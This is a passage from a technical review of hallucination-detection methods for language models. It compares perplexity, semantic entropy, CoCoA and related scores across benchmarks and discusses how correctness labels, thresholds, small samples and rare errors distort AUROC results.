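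| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT-NLI | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Science problems | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Tool use | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
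| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

SAPLMA had an advantage because it trained on 60% of each dataset, while the other three methods in the table needed no labels. Access to hidden states isn't enough by itself to improve detection. With Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that use internal states averaged 0.659, and those that use only token probabilities averaged 0.665. Methods in the first group ranged from 0.567 to 0.755.

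Perplexity had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and task, although semantic entropy takes several times as much computation. Vashurin and colleagues had already noted in the 2024 LM-Polygraph benchmark that scores based on token probabilities, which take little computation, often match scores that take more.

These numbers may be unreliable, though. None of the roughly 540 AUROC figures behind the table is below 0.5, although dozens are only just above it. Scores with no real signal should fall on either side of 0.5 about equally often, so the benchmark probably reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round. A monitor in use can't do that without labelled answers. Wrong-way rankings may be a real problem, since Cherif (2026) found in *HalluScan* that semantic entropy rated correct answers from very small models as riskier than wrong ones.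 Perplexity and length-normalised entropy also have the same AUROC to four digits in five of the 32 combinations, which looks like a copying error.

Semantic entropy may have performed poorly in mathematics because whole solutions were compared instead of final answers. Two solutions can reach the same number by different steps, and an equivalence test that reads the whole solution may count them as different answers. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) extracted the final answers before comparing them. Semantic entropy then detected a one-billion-parameter model's errors on 250 GSM8K problems with an AUROC of 0.871. An early version of their system had compared full responses to "What is the capital of Australia?" Several samples correctly named Canberra but added different invented details, which raised the entropy almost to its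 maximum.

### When the format leaves little to correct

The gain from grouping also depends on how freely the model can word its answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two models on three sets of factual questions, with and without five example answers in the prompt. The table gives the average AUROC, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether answers were correct.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | Llama-3.1-8B, five examples | Mistral-7B, no examples | Mistral-7B, five examples |
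|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.617 | 0.759 | 0.633 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Difference | 0.143 | 0.014 | 0.079 | 0.073 |

For Llama, including five examples in the prompt improved error detection nearly as much as grouping answers by meaning. The examples probably made the answer format consistent, which left little variation in wording for grouping to remove. With the examples, perplexity, which needs no extra samples, scored 0.784, slightly better than semantic entropy. For Mistral, the difference barely changed, perhaps because the model followed the examples less closely.

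Most tests in this field use short answers, which are the easier case. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that most reference answers in the usual question sets are one or two words long. A small gain on those sets is therefore little evidence of how well a correction works on paragraphs.

They also found that adjusting token probabilities by importance was counterproductive in most settings, whereas SAR clearly beat surprisal on HalluEntity. This may be because the tests compare different things. HalluEntity compares names with words such as "on", so giving unimportant words a low weight directly improves the ranking. A test on whole answers compares one answer with another, and both contain such words, so the low weight helps less.

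### Token probability combined with agreement

Token probabilities belong to the answer that the user sees, and agreement between samples is less sensitive to wording. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply the two. If $u(y)$ is a token-based score for the answer $y$, and $g(y, y_i)$ is its similarity to the $i$-th of $M$ samples, the combined score is

$$U(y) = u(y)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1-g(y,y_i)\bigr)$$

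In the earlier example, the correct answer about Canberra had a mean entropy of 0.49 bits and the wrong answer about Almaty had 0.36. If the samples differ from the Canberra answer by 0.05 on average and from the Almaty answer by 0.5, multiplying entropy by difference gives 0.02 for Canberra and 0.18 for Almaty. The wrong answer then has the higher score, as it should.

The next table uses the earlier rejection scale, where 0 is random rejection and 1 is ideal. The figures are averages over three base models with seven or eight billion parameters.

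| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.582 | 0.613 | 0.366 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.477 | 0.384 | 0.191 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.453 | 0.430 | 0.164 |
| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.610 | 0.670 | 0.377 |

CoCoA beat its token-based score alone in 26 of 27 comparisons, and agreement alone also in 26 of 27. But most of its strength comes from perplexity, and on summaries it added almost nothing. It also needs the extra samples, so *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as potentially too computationally demanding where speed is critical. Multiplication also doesn't help with confident errors. If every sample repeats the same wrong answer, the second factor is close to zero, and so is the product, even if the token probabilities showed some doubt.

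Adding a token score can also make error detection worse. On GSM8K, Pishehvar and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.871 to 0.852 with ten samples, but raised it from 0.791 to 0.804 with three. On artificial arithmetic problems, the token score was worse than chance, and adding it lowered AUROC from 0.830 to 0.752.

### Labels that depend on wording

To compute AUROC, researchers first have to mark each answer right or wrong. Many use the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L to compare each answer with a reference, and count a score of at least 0.3 or 0.5 as correct. If the reference is a single word, a correct answer of $n$ words that contains it scores

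$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

"It's Canberra" scores 0.67 and passes, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29, so even the lower threshold marks it as a hallucination. A monitor that wrongly gives the longer answer a high risk score is then counted as detecting an error, while one that ignores the extra words is counted as missing one. These labels therefore understate how much the correction helps.

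The choice of correctness labels can greatly affect measured error detection. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open with ROUGE-L labels and only 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini's labels. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing the content, raised AUROC with ROUGE-L labels from 0.852 to 0.964.

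Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random labelling mistakes pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour any method. If half the answers are right, randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74 and one of 0.70 to 0.66, so the order stays the same. Mistakes that depend on something the monitor also responds to, such as length, can change the order. Across four datasets and four models, length alone looked competitive as a monitor when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when language models judged the answers.

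Answer length may still be a real signal of errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, *The Illusion of Progress* found an AUROC of 0.713 for the average length of Mistral's sampled answers, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. If a method performs little better than length, its score doesn't establish that it detects uncertainty about meaning.

Language-model judges can also mislabel answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 answers. When prompted to treat any detail missing from the reference as a hallucination, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human annotator had accepted. A prompt that distinguished such details from contradictions reduced this to 40. Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well with either prompt. ROUGE-L agreed best with the human labels at thresholds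 between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual ones.

Because answers can be labelled in many ways, a researcher can choose a labelling rule that favours their preferred method. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried this with perplexity, which was among the three best scores in 12.5% of their tests when they averaged over several judges, and in 44% when they picked the labelling rule that suited it. With a single judge, random variation also hid many of the differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved that variation.

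### Easy questions, small samples and tuned thresholds

A monitor can score well just by detecting which questions are hard. On the artificial arithmetic problems of Pishehvar and colleagues, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A rule that only multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations, without using a model, reached 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, however, the number of steps in the reference solution reached only 0.649, far below semantic entropy's 0.871, so there the sampled answers did contain information about the particular problem.

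The two arithmetic runs used the same 96 questions and the same models, and differed only in the random samples. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore don't treat AUROC differences below about 0.04 as findings in their setting. Many of the gains reported for corrections to semantic entropy are smaller than that, although averaging over many datasets makes small gains more credible. Their 15-question pilot was much less reliable, giving the token score an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.431 on 96 questions.

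Choosing thresholds on the test data adds another bias. Valjakka and colleagues measured this bias for ROUGE-L labels on Llama's answers. Agreement with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.403 with the best threshold for those answers and 0.353 with thresholds chosen on other answers. The precision figures for HalluEntity also use thresholds chosen on the test data, so a monitor with a threshold fixed in advance would probably raise even more false alarms.

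### False flags in a thousand tokens

Even an accurate AUROC can mislead when the monitor reads every token, because errors are so rare. Take a text of 1,000 tokens, 5 of which are errors, and a detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct tokens:

$$0.80 \times 5 = 4 \text{ true flags}, \qquad 0.05 \times 995 \approx 50 \text{ false flags}$$

Only about one flag in 13 is right, even though the detector is very good by the usual measure. Its AUROC is about 0.96 if the scores of correct and wrong tokens follow normal distributions with the same spread. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 4 of the 995 correct tokens, or 0.4%.

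AUROC also barely reflects the benefit of removing harmless tokens. Suppose 20 of the 50 false flags are on sentence openings. Moving these 20 tokens from the top of the ranking to the bottom would eliminate 40% of the false flags but raise AUROC by at most $20/995$, or about 0.02. A method can also raise AUROC without removing any false flags, by ranking errors above more of the predictable tokens when both are far below any sensible threshold.

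The number of false flags per 1,000 tokens at a fixed rate of detected errors is more informative for this kind of monitor. The area under the precision-recall curve also helps, since it depends on how many of the flags are correct.

### The missing test

None of these benchmarks directly measures whether a monitor can separate harmless high-entropy tokens from doubt about the facts. A benchmark that did would need text from a model whose next-token probabilities are available. One set of labels would mark the false statements, and another would record whether the likely alternatives at each high-entropy position lead to text that is just as true.

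Experimenters could produce the second set by resampling. At each high-entropy position, the model would generate ten continuations from the original token and ten from each of three alternatives, and a fact-checker would compare the results. If a fifth of 1,000 tokens have high entropy, this would require 8,000 continuations. Experimenters could reduce that to 2,000 by randomly sampling 50 positions, and many continuations could stop at the end of the sentence.

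The researchers would then set each monitor's threshold on separate text so that it catches, say, 80% of the errors. On the test text, they would count false flags separately for harmless branching points, true facts that the model was unsure of, and everything else. A successful correction would reduce false flags at harmless branching points without missing more errors. It should also beat a simple rule based on word type and position in the sentence, given how well such a rule could do on HalluEntity.

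No existing dataset among those discussed here has both sets of labels, but several have part of what is needed:

- HalluEntity labels function words and sentence openings as well as names. But it doesn't record whether the alternatives were harmless, and the probabilities come from models that didn't write the text.
- HADES and CLIFF have labels for individual tokens, but their creators made the errors by altering human-written text, so the errors don't come from a model's own choices.
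- The image captions of Xiao and Wang have hand-labelled verbs and the captioning model's own entropy. They show how often a high-entropy verb was suitable, but not whether its alternatives were, and they are short texts from old systems.
- The forking tokens of Pang and colleagues come with continuations from the alternatives, but their test checks whether the final answer changes, not whether it is true.

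RAGTruth probably comes closest, since it marks hallucinations in ordinary model responses and Snel and Oh have already recomputed the token distributions. (*OpenHalDet* also includes RAGTruth, but uses only one label per response.) RAGTruth lacks the second set of labels, which researchers could add by continuing a sample of its responses from their high-entropy positions.
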